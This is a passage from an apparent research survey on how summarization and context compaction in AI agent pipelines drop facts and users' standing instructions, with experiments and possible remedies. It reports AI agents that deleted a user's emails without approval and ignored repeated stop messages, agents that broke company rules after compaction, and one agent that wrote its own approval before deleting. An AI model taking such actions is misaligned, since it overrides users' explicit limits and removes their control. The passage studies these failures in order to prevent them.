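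In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) judged market reports by whether readers' trades turned out to be right, without comparing those trades with decisions made from the source material. Three models and three experienced investors chose stocks after reading reports by either journalists or GPT-4o. Each reader saw two kinds of GPT-4o morning brief, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons the trades were more accurate than after the journalists' briefs. With end-of-day reports, all three models did better with the journalists' version, while the people mostly did better with GPT-4o's, so which report works better may depend on the reader.

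Neither the human nor the model investors consistently beat chance when they relied on summaries alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's briefs favored good news, because investors who read them sold less. But the model investors also bought much less. With one of the two kinds of brief, sales made up 23 percent of their trades, compared with 24 percent after the journalists' briefs, so the briefs may have discouraged the models from trading in general.

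### Shorter and longer summaries

Lee and colleagues' flip rates come from summaries 4 percent as long as the original document, and longer summaries might flip fewer decisions. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, cite a study of 13 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which the typical compaction removed 72.8 percent of the context. That leaves more than a quarter, so the flip rates may be too high for such agents. They may be too low for the pump case, where 300 words replace about 100,000 tokens, well under 1 percent.

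Lee and colleagues tested the effect of summary length on 150 documents, using summaries of 5 to 40 bullets and Gemini as the receiver. Longer summaries moved Gemini's beliefs less, especially when the limit rose from 20 bullets to 40. But even at 40 bullets, the flip rate stayed well above the rereading floor.

Heavy condensing doesn't always change results, either. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDE*, built a system that rates research ideas by comparing them with earlier papers. They tested it on 1,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and checked how many of its 300 highest-rated submissions the conference had accepted. In one test, the system read one or two earlier papers for each idea, either in full or as summaries about one-sixteenth as long:

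| Receiver | Accepted, with full papers | Accepted, with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7% | 46.7% |

Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible, and for their purpose it is. Summaries also had an advantage, because more of them fit into the context window. When the system read summarized sections from ten related papers per category, the figures rose to between 47.7 and 50.3 percent. With the same number of tokens, it might have read only one or two full papers, and the choice of those papers would also shape the decision.

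But this test differs from Lee and colleagues' in two ways that make a loss harder to see. The system summarized only the earlier papers and described the idea under review the same way each time. If those papers had little influence on the rating, condensing them could hardly change it. The test also compared totals rather than individual decisions. After reading summaries, DeepSeek-R1 could have chosen a substantially different set of 300 submissions and still scored 46.7 percent.

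Satish and colleagues show that a stable total can hide many changes in individual results. Their agent solved 53 of 100 software problems when it kept its full history, and 52 when a program cleared old tool results and a model summarized the rest. With the condensed history, the agent failed at eight problems it had solved before and solved seven new ones. They counted a problem as solved if the agent succeeded in at least two of three attempts, which removes some of the chance variation. There is no rereading floor for this comparison, so it isn't clear how many of the 15 changes the condensing caused.

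The effect of a summary also depends on the task. Salle and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether they condensed their histories early or late. They attribute this to the benchmarks, which have a fixed goal and let the agent save its work in files. An agent that forgets a detail can often reopen the file. But the user's instructions about how to do the work may exist only in the conversation, so saved files protect them less well than they protect the finished product.

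An investment decision is harder to get right from a summary when the orchestrator can't reopen the report, and harder still when the decision depends on many scattered facts. Salle and colleagues point to a GPT-5 agent in *Recursive Language Models* that worked from its own summaries. The agent scored 70.5 percent on research questions whose answers were in a few documents, but 0.1 percent on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input.

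## When a summary drops an instruction

When a summary leaves out an instruction, an agent working from that summary may do something the user had forbidden. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *side constraint* for a standing instruction on how to carry out a task, such as "ask before deleting".

Such an instruction is easy to lose because the task makes sense without it. Suppose the investment firm tells its agent to research the pump maker but place no orders without approval. After compaction, the summary might give the goal, findings and next step correctly but omit the need for approval. "Buy the shares" then looks like something the agent can do without asking.

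### An inbox deletion in February 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, reported that an AI agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox without permission. Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her posts on his blog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model access to a person's email, calendar and other accounts. Yue had asked the agent which emails it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This approach had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

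Her screenshots show four messages sent from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m. The first asked what the agent was doing and the other three told it to stop, but it kept executing commands until she reached the computer it was running on. Losing the original instruction can't explain why the agent ignored these later ones.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and her post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another post, in which she said she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find. She added that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out yet, so a leftover instruction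 could also have contributed.

### The same task, repeated 100 times

Wang and colleagues built an experiment around the incident. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the agent. Each session followed the same steps:

1. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told.
2. The agent read the emails in batches of up to 25, and scripted replies told it to keep going.
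3. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model condensed it, using the summary prompt from OpenClaw.
4. The agent went on from the summary after a message such as "Continue", which didn't authorize any deletion.

The delete tool worked without a separate approval step, so only the instruction stood between the agent and the emails.

The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it deleted at least one email after compaction in 30 of them.

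Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. Each summary was used in five sessions, so the instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 where the instruction was present (8 percent). These percentages are less certain than they would be if each session had its own summary.

In one session, the summary also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. This goes beyond omission because the source doesn't support the new description.

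### How often summaries keep a rule

To see whether the problem was general, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form." They put each one at the start of long histories of tool use, web research and chat. Another model judged whether the summary still included the constraint. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them.

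On average, the summaries kept the rule 17 percent of the time. The table gives the results for the language models that wrote the summaries. The general prompt is Anthropic's earlier default, which doesn't mention standing instructions. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

| Summarizer | Prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | General | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
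| Gemma-4-E4B | General | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17 percent figure depends heavily on which methods the researchers included. Two of them are simple programs, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes low-information words, and both kept almost none of the rules. The three open models in the table kept about 9 percent of the rules on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50 percent, although it summarized longer histories and was tested on fewer cases.

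The chat figures probably exaggerate the problem because Wang and colleagues joined about 128 separate conversations to make each chat history. A summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the last, even though the user had said it applied for the rest of the session. But the research histories were mostly single continuous tasks, and the open models lost at least 80 percent of the rules there too. The researchers also collected 126 constraints that programmers had written into real requests for software changes, and no method they tested on them kept more than 28.6 percent.

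Summaries kept later rules more often. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, summaries of the tool-use histories kept 36 percent of rules from the first user message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the most recent one. The researchers suggest that this is because later rules are closer to the request for a summary, but users tend to give standing instructions at the beginning. Calling a rule important or saying that it applied to the whole session helped, but doing both added little.

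In a further test, an agent with tools received a request to which one of six rules applied, and a judge model decided whether the agent had obeyed the rule. It obeyed 73 percent of the time with the full history and 32 percent after compaction. When the rule was never stated, the agent still acted consistently with it 28 percent of the time, so compaction removed nearly all of the rule's influence. When the researchers placed the rule directly after the summary, the agent obeyed 99.7 percent of the time. The 73 percent rate therefore shows that a rule at the start of a long history had already lost some force before compaction.

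### Testing the summarizer and the agent separately

An agent that breaks a rule after compaction may have received a bad summary, or it may be more willing than other models to do what the rule forbids. These causes are hard to tell apart when the same model writes the summary and acts on it, but Chen (2026) separated them in *Governance Decay*.

In a typical episode, a company rule forbids sending email outside the company. The agent does a long stretch of routine work, and then the user asks it to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's action violates the rule. Chen ran 1,323 episodes across seven models and seven conditions. No model broke a rule while the full history was in view. After the history was compacted, the models broke the rule in 30 percent of episodes.

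When nobody had stated a rule, the rate was 47 percent, so a single compaction moved the models almost two-thirds of the way to that rate. Individual models ranged from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 and 4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen deliberately set a tight word limit for the summaries. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7 to 28 percent. The headline figure therefore applies to very short summaries, and an agent that writes itself a page of notes would probably commit fewer violations.

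Almost everything depended on whether the rule was still in the summary. Chen had three judge models vote on 81 episodes. The rule survived in 18 of them, and the agent never broke it. It was missing from the other 63, and the agent broke it in 40 percent of those. The overall rate is then a product of two parts:

violation rate = share of summaries that drop the rule × violation rate once it is gone

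With these numbers, that is 0.78 × 0.40, or about 0.31. The summarizer determines how often the rule is left out. How often the agent then takes the forbidden action depends on its default behavior and on how the summary describes the remaining work.

To compare the two influences, Chen had each of three models act on summaries written by itself and by the other two. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation. Each figure comes from 15 episodes.

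| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Claude acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's summaries kept violations low whichever model acted on them. But GLM was not especially reliable when it acted on other models' summaries. It broke the rule in 53 percent of episodes after reading a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, compared with 7 percent after reading its own. A developer who tested GLM only with its own summaries would conclude that it was safe, but switching to a different summarizer could make it unsafe.

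The summarizer affected the violation rate about twice as much as the agent did, but a cautious agent still prevented many violations. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summarizer and not the agent is therefore too strong. Averaged over the table, changing the summarizer moved the rate by up to 51 percentage points, and changing the agent moved it by up to 26. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33 percent (5 of 15 episodes) when Claude acted to 93 percent (14 of 15) when DeepSeek did, a gap too large to put down to chance.

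Another test on GLM suggests that the missing rule was the cause. When Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, GLM broke it 60 percent of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero. GLM also never broke the rule when it worked from an uncondensed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't responsible, at least at that modest size.

### Local rules and general safety norms

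Five of Chen's nine rules were local rules a particular company might have, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English. The other four were general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the local rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of the general norms by only 6.

These figures count broken rules, not missing ones, so the summaries may have dropped local rules and the other kind equally often. The difference is that developers train models to refuse requests such as disclosing a social security number, so a model will usually refuse even if the rule has vanished from its context. Its training doesn't cover this company's rule that status reports go through a different channel, and without that rule, emailing a lawyer is ordinary, helpful behavior.

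Yue's instruction was local in the same way, since people use such agents to tidy their inboxes. In the pump case, an agent might still refuse to trade on stolen information after compaction but buy shares without the approval the firm required. A safety test that covered only widely accepted prohibitions would miss both problems.

The effect of compaction also depended on how a rule reached the agent. Many systems exempt the *system message*, the developer's opening instructions, from compaction, and when Chen put local rules there, compaction caused no additional violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rules arrived as a user's instruction, by 45 when they arrived as an entry in the agent's stored memory, and by 33 when they arrived as the output of a tool. A user who thinks of a restriction halfway through a conversation normally can't put it in the system message.

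### Why benchmark scores barely change

Dropped instructions barely show up in task scores. Salle and colleagues found that compacting early or late made little difference to two leading models' scores, and they also checked what happened to the rules.

One of their benchmarks asks an agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary in a run dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth dropped about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6.

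Salle and colleagues then turned to 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 instructions that still applied when compaction occurred, and a judge checked whether the next summary kept them. It kept 81 percent, but the losses were very uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature request | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
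| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Limit on scope | Don't touch a certain part of the code | 36.8% |

A second judge, from another developer, found somewhat more losses overall but the same contrast between features and the other two kinds.

The researchers suspect that models write summaries to continue the task. An agent can't continue without knowing what to build, but it can continue, incorrectly, without knowing that it should pause for review. It can also recover a lost feature request from saved files, but those files don't record the user's instruction to leave part of the code alone.

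Benchmarks rarely detect such losses, because they usually have no user who adds restrictions later and they grade the finished product. A violation may not lower the grade, and downloading the original program's source code could raise it. Salle and colleagues found that scores stayed roughly flat as compactions increased, but declined when every rule-breaking run was given a zero. With that adjustment, runs without compaction averaged 0.03 below the norm for their task, and runs with 32 or more compactions averaged 0.28 below it. This is only suggestive, because there were few violations and longer runs have both more compactions and more opportunities to break a rule.

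The same study gives one reason for caution about the larger effects in the other experiments: real summaries kept 81 percent of instructions, compared with 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the real sessions included many feature requests, which summaries rarely lose. Their instructions also concerned the work at hand, while Wang and colleagues' rules had no connection to the surrounding conversation and were therefore easier to overlook. A user of a strong coding agent will probably lose far fewer instructions than were lost in those tests, but the ones lost will often be restrictions.

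Second, losing a rule led to little measurable harm. In the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a rule 0.6 percent of the time after a summary dropped it and 0.3 percent of the time after a summary kept it. In the real sessions, among instructions that became relevant again, agents violated 29 percent of the dropped ones and 19 percent of the kept ones. Either difference could be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain most of Opus 4.6's violations, because 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs had broken a rule before the first summary.

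These results are compatible with Chen's. Each of Chen's episodes ended with a request that would break the missing rule, whereas half of the dropped instructions in the real sessions never became relevant again. Chen's rates apply when a task conflicts with a forgotten rule. Most forgotten rules are never tested this way, but a single conflict could do harm if the agent has permission to trade or delete files.

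### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summarizer to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses. Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying this to the general prompt. In the chat histories, it raised the share of rules that survived from 1.3 to 24.8 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent with Qwen3, so most rules still disappeared. Summarizing shorter histories also helps, but an agent that summarizes earlier may have to do so more often, and each new summary can lose something.

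A user can also repeat the rule after compaction. In the inbox experiment, restating it in the first message after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

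Restating the rule worked much better in the test with separate requests, where the agent obeyed 99.7 percent of the time. The inbox task may be harder because deletion is the obvious next step and the summary may already have described it as the job. The agent then has to weigh the restated rule against the rest of the summary. Users also have to notice the compaction before they can restate the rule, and Yue learned of it too late.

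With *constraint extraction*, the summarizer no longer has to preserve the user's instructions. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and lists any new instructions that are meant to last. The system attaches this list after every summary. Because the model reads one message at a time, it doesn't have to pick out a rule from 100,000 tokens of other material.

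The list contained the inserted rule in 90 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the kind of history. When asked to choose between an obedient and a disobedient response, an agent chose the obedient one 93 to 96 percent of the time with the list and about 54 percent of the time without it. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history.

But extraction was least reliable for rules about actions, such as not sending messages, which often have the most serious consequences when broken. It kept 83 percent of these in chat histories. The extractor also reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a company policy document. And the procedure has no step for removing rules from the list, so if the user later says "go ahead and delete those", the old prohibition stays on the list beside the new permission.

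*Pinning* requires someone to identify the rule first. The software around the model then stores the rule's exact wording, protects it from compaction and reinserts it after every summary. In Chen's tests, this eliminated violations for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. The agents also completed 99 percent of similar but permitted requests, such as a purchase under the spending limit, compared with 90 percent when the rule was somewhere in the full history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

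The zero is encouraging, but Chen's episodes ended with one clear request that plainly broke one clear rule. The inbox agent had a long task that kept leading back to the forbidden action, and it sometimes deleted emails even with the rule in its context. Pinning also requires a quotable rule, so it can't cover expectations the user never stated, and a forged operator message can sometimes override a pinned rule.

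A compaction method that keeps the oldest message as well as the most recent ones also prevented every violation in Chen's tests. But the rule always came at the start of those sessions, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method preserves instructions that a user gives later.

A developer can build some rules into the agent's tools instead of relying on its context. In the inbox experiment, a delete tool that waited for the user to press a button would have stopped all 30 unapproved deletions, whatever the summary left out. The investment firm could likewise have its trading software reject any order that lacks a manager's approval. Rules such as "use primary sources" are much harder to build into a tool, so the agent still needs to have them in its context and follow them.

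## What happens over several summarizing steps

Large pipelines often summarize information more than once. In the pump case, the firm might place a sector agent between the worker and the orchestrator. The worker condenses the 10-K to 300 words, the sector agent condenses ten such summaries to one page, and the orchestrator decides from that page. Each message passed from one agent to the next is a *hop*. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a single summary changed a quarter to a third of the investment judgments. Further hops could add to the damage, and later agents may or may not be able to repair it.

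### The data processing inequality

The limit on the compressor-predictor chain comes from a theorem of information theory, the *data processing inequality*, which also applies to longer chains. If an agent knows a source only through a message, nothing it does with the message can increase the information it has about the source. Call the source X and the successive messages Z₁, Z₂ and so on:

X → Z₁ → Z₂ → … → Zₙ

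Each message depends on the source only through the message before it. The theorem then gives

I(X; Zₙ) ≤ … ≤ I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁)

where I is again mutual information. If the worker leaves out the contract's end date, neither the sector agent nor the orchestrator can recover it from the messages.

The limit also applies to future questions about the source. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) writes it as I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X), where A is the answer to such a question. A summarizer usually has to choose what to keep before it knows the question. Summaries tend to preserve the prominent points and a coherent story, while later questions often depend on exact values, units, dates or rejected options.

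The theorem sets a maximum on how much information can remain, but it doesn't require any loss, since an agent that copies a message word for word loses nothing. *ConCise* (2026) applies the theorem to an agent that rewrites a running summary after each round of searching, and concludes that early facts decay steadily unless the agent retrieves them again. But the theorem shows only that information about those facts can't increase. *MaxIM* (2026) derives a limit on the loss. Under its assumptions, if each update loses at most ε of the relevant information, then t updates lose at most t × ε. The actual loss may be far smaller.

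The inequality also covers only the amount of information, not the direction of a slant, so the number of bits lost is a poor guide to framing power. If a worker writes "decline" about every good company and "invest" about every bad one, its messages preserve the distinction perfectly. A receiver that knew the code could decide correctly every time, but one that took the messages at face value would always be wrong. Conversely, a summary can discard nearly everything in a filing and still lead to the same decision as the full text.

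Finally, the limit stops applying when a later agent reads the original source. If the sector agent opens the 10-K, its message no longer depends only on the worker's summary. *H-Mem+* (2026) makes a related point about memory systems that arrange summaries in a tree. The arrangement alone doesn't establish that each summary depends only on the one below it, so a developer has to check what each agent reads.

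### Why 90 percent per hop may not mean 59 percent after five

A common way to estimate how many facts survive is to multiply the shares kept at each step. If each step keeps 90 percent of the facts, five steps keep 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. This assumes that every step loses the same share and that a fact's chance of surviving doesn't depend on what kind of fact it is or how many steps it has already survived.

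A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a source contains 100 facts. Eighty, such as the company's name and revenue, survive every hop. The other 20 are caveats, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving each hop. On average, 90 facts remain after the first hop, as in the common estimate, but about 81 remain after five hops (80 + 20 × 0.5⁵).

The multiplication exaggerates the total loss when some facts are more likely to survive than others. It also doesn't show which facts disappear. In the example, 81 percent of the facts reach the end, but on average fewer than one of the 20 caveats does. Losing only the caveats could easily change the orchestrator's decision.

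A later step can also be much worse than the earlier ones. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a line about someone's favorite skincare brand as GPT-6 Luna repeatedly rewrites a summary of what it knows about the person. After eight sessions, the line was 40 percent of the way through a 340-word summary. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the line, with almost the same wording, was 93 percent of the way through. The next five rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the system cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each, and the line disappeared.

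In a test that stopped at session 30, this fact would have survived perfectly. The cuts also removed whatever else was near the end, so the losses weren't independent.

### Chains in which content decays

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back. By the tenth round, the story was that a bus had been fined. By the hundredth, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

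Translating through French reduced factual accuracy slightly, while translating through Thai reduced it much more. In the hardest version, two models translated each text through four languages and then back into English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the original supported only about 5 percent of the statements in the result.

The decay also depended on the settings. When Mohamed and colleagues made one model's word choice almost deterministic on the French route, its accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A stricter prompt also helped. These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and translation differs from summarizing, although repeated rephrasing in English also reduced accuracy.

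Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a setup closer to an agent pipeline. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers repeated the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details from the article.

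On average, 8.8 details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the number of details leveled off at around nine. If each step had kept 90 percent of the details, about three would have remained after 20 steps and practically none after 100.

| Kind of detail | Share surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Place name | 100% |
| Organization name | 50% |
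| Dates | 35% |
| Vote count | 30% |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations and durations | Under 25% |

Claims and hedges had a half-life of one step, so even a short pipeline would lose many of them. The exact percentages are a poor guide to names or dates in general, because the article contained only one tracked place name, one organization and one vote count.

One of the hedged statements was a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that such statements may lose their qualifiers and end up sounding more certain. In their next experiment, repeated transmission also made some texts less certain. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions' certainty scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and all ended near 4.4.

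If that pattern holds for company reports, a chain of summaries would make a tentative risk note sound firmer and a boastful forecast sound milder. The orchestrator would then have trouble telling which claims were confident in the original filing.

A third text presented three views on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 views out of three remained, and only 59 percent of the final texts still mentioned that the issue involved trade-offs. The model rarely wrote in favor of one side, and mostly replaced "some people think" with an analytical framework. The count of surviving views is probably too low, because a program counted them by keyword and could miss views the model had reworded.

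The researchers also tried to recover lost details by asking the model to rewrite the final message for a human reader. The average rose only from 8.7 to 8.8 details, as one would expect from the data processing inequality. People who read texts from the end of the chains found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. A reader may therefore have little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

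### Chains in which content survives

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found almost no decay with a strong model. Each test began with a short work brief containing twelve facts, such as who owned a task, its deadline and what the team must not do. An agent restated the whole brief in a set format. The next agent saw only that message, and the chain continued for six hops. A strong model then answered twelve questions from each message, and a program checked the answers against the original facts.

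With DeepSeek-V4-Flash passing on the messages, at least 97 percent of the facts survived six hops in all five formats. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, between 61 and 82 percent survived.

The small model's pattern of losses depended on the format. When it wrote prose under an instruction to keep every fact, it retained 96 percent after the first hop and 82 percent after the sixth. That fits a steady loss of about 3 percent per hop, so the multiplication works reasonably well here. When it had to fit the facts into a fixed set of labeled fields, it lost 20 percent at the first hop, where it had to convert the brief, but only about 5 percentage points over the next five, where it had to copy the completed fields.

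Summarizers that copy faithfully also copy errors. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced the task owner's name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name survived three more hops in 83 to 100 percent of these chains, depending on the format. The true name survived about as often in matching chains without the change. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

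Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so the agents had no way to correct it. They might correct an error that clashed with other facts, but Zeng didn't test planted errors with the strong model. In the pump case, if the worker falsely reported a three-year contract, a faithful sector agent would probably pass that on. It would presumably pass on a one-sided selection of true facts just as readily.

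### Copying, condensing and transforming

The agents in these experiments had different tasks. Zeng's agents had to pass on everything. Ghafouri and Ferrara's were told to share the important parts, so each could drop a little more as unimportant. Mohamed and colleagues' models had to translate or rephrase the text at every step. Zeng argues that severe decay requires a weak model or a task that changes the content, and cites *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages.

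Extra work alone doesn't seem to cause the decay. When Zeng also asked each strong agent to explain which part of the brief was most urgent, the share of facts that survived changed by less than 2 percentage points. This supports the view that copying faithfully is easier than condensing or transforming. But the studies also differ in their models, texts and number of steps, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

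*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reran a telephone game played by 15 agents and changed only the instruction. The original prompt told agents to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message's meaning drifted significantly faster. The drift wasn't significantly different from that of agents told to be as *inaccurate* as possible, but the result was close to the threshold (p = 0.079), so a real difference is quite possible.

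An experiment whose prompt includes an instruction to be accurate can therefore miss drift that would appear in a pipeline without that instruction. The same caution applies to Zeng's 97 percent, because every agent was told to reissue the complete brief.

Telling a summarizer to be accurate isn't enough to provide the same protection. The worker must leave out most of the 10-K to meet its length limit, but the sector agent could forward the worker's 300 words unchanged. A pipeline that condenses once and then copies should lose less information than one in which every agent summarizes the previous summary.

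### Rules an agent has to work out

The first agent could copy the facts in Zeng's briefs. But an agent's most useful knowledge is sometimes a conclusion it can reach only by combining many observations. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested whether such knowledge survives a chain of notes.

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent had to work out that two lamps showed the correct settings for two dials, and that pressing a certain button started a countdown. Each attempt, or *life*, was scored from 0 to 5. In one setup, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Each agent after the first saw only the previous note and its own life.

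All six models learned less through the notes than as a single agent. For four of them, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. For the other two, the eighth agent matched the single agent's performance in its second or third life.

Liu then changed one part of the handoff at a time. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four lives, in the ten worlds where its chain lost the most:

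| What each new agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Nothing new, because the same agent continued with its whole history | 4.24 |

The total loss is the difference between the last score and the first, and it divides exactly into three parts:

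total loss = changing the agent + compressing once + compressing repeatedly

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss. Repeated compression caused 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The 70 percent figure is probably somewhat too high as a general estimate, because Liu chose the worlds with the largest losses, and chance may have made some of them look worse than they were. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61 percent.

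With GPT-6.1 Sol, 89 percent of the correct facts in one note were still correct in the next. But a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time. The length limit wasn't the main obstacle, since the designer of each world could state all its rules within 300 characters. A rule that takes several lives to discover begins as observations that seem unimportant on their own, and if each writer leaves them out, no later writer can put them together.

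Asking writers for better notes helped little. Liu told them to record their evidence, to revise the inherited note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but none of these instructions recovered as much as access to the record did. Longer notes helped more. When notes could run to 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the notes could include observations as well as conclusions.

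An agent that follows the pump maker through months of trade news could lose a warning in this way. In March it reads that the large customer has delayed an order, and in June that the customer has hired pump engineers. Either item could look too minor for a running summary. Together they suggest that the customer may not renew, but an agent can connect them only if it still has the March article or a summary that mentions it. The experiment's worlds are artificial, so the size of the loss may not carry over to company research. The result is still a good reason to write each new summary from the original record where a developer can keep one.

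### Showing a later stage the source again

*Re-grounding* means showing a later agent the original source or problem again. Ao and colleagues explain why it can help when more reasoning can't. They divide an agent's risk of a wrong decision into two parts:

risk = V(H) + e(H)

Here H is the information the agent has, V(H) is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with that information, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it badly. Thinking longer or having a second agent review the decision can reduce e(H), but only new information can reduce V(H).

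In a test on eight scheduling problems, a planner that saw only reports from other agents made the correct decision in five. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, because the planner had already made the best possible use of them. A reviewer that could open the source records got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records. Eight cases is a small sample, but the researchers calculated that the errors came from missing information, not poor reasoning.

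Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the value of re-grounding on a much larger scale. They split the solution of a math problem into stages, each a separate call to the same model. In the strict version, only the first stage saw the problem, and each later stage saw only the previous stage's output. In the full version, every stage also saw the problem. The difference in accuracy is the *decomposition tax*:

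tax = accuracy (full) − accuracy (strict)

The largest tax in the main tests came from Gemma 3 12B in a four-stage pipeline. It solved 15.0 percent of the problems in the strict version and 55.5 percent in the full one, a tax of 40.5 percentage points. Even with re-grounding, the pipeline solved fewer problems than the model did when it handled the whole problem in one call, which was 79.5 percent.

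The gain came from the problem's content, not from the extra text. In a control test on a second set of problems, Bu and colleagues blanked out all, or all but one, of each problem's words while keeping its length and layout, and this recovered nothing. Showing half of the words recovered almost nothing, so a later agent may need nearly the whole problem to benefit.

Much of the tax depended on a single instruction. In a three-stage pipeline, one prompt asked for the numerical quantities and the question, and another also asked for "every relationship stated between them". Bu and colleagues combined each with a list format and a prose format. These are the resulting taxes for Gemma 3 12B, in percentage points:

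| What the stage had to keep | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

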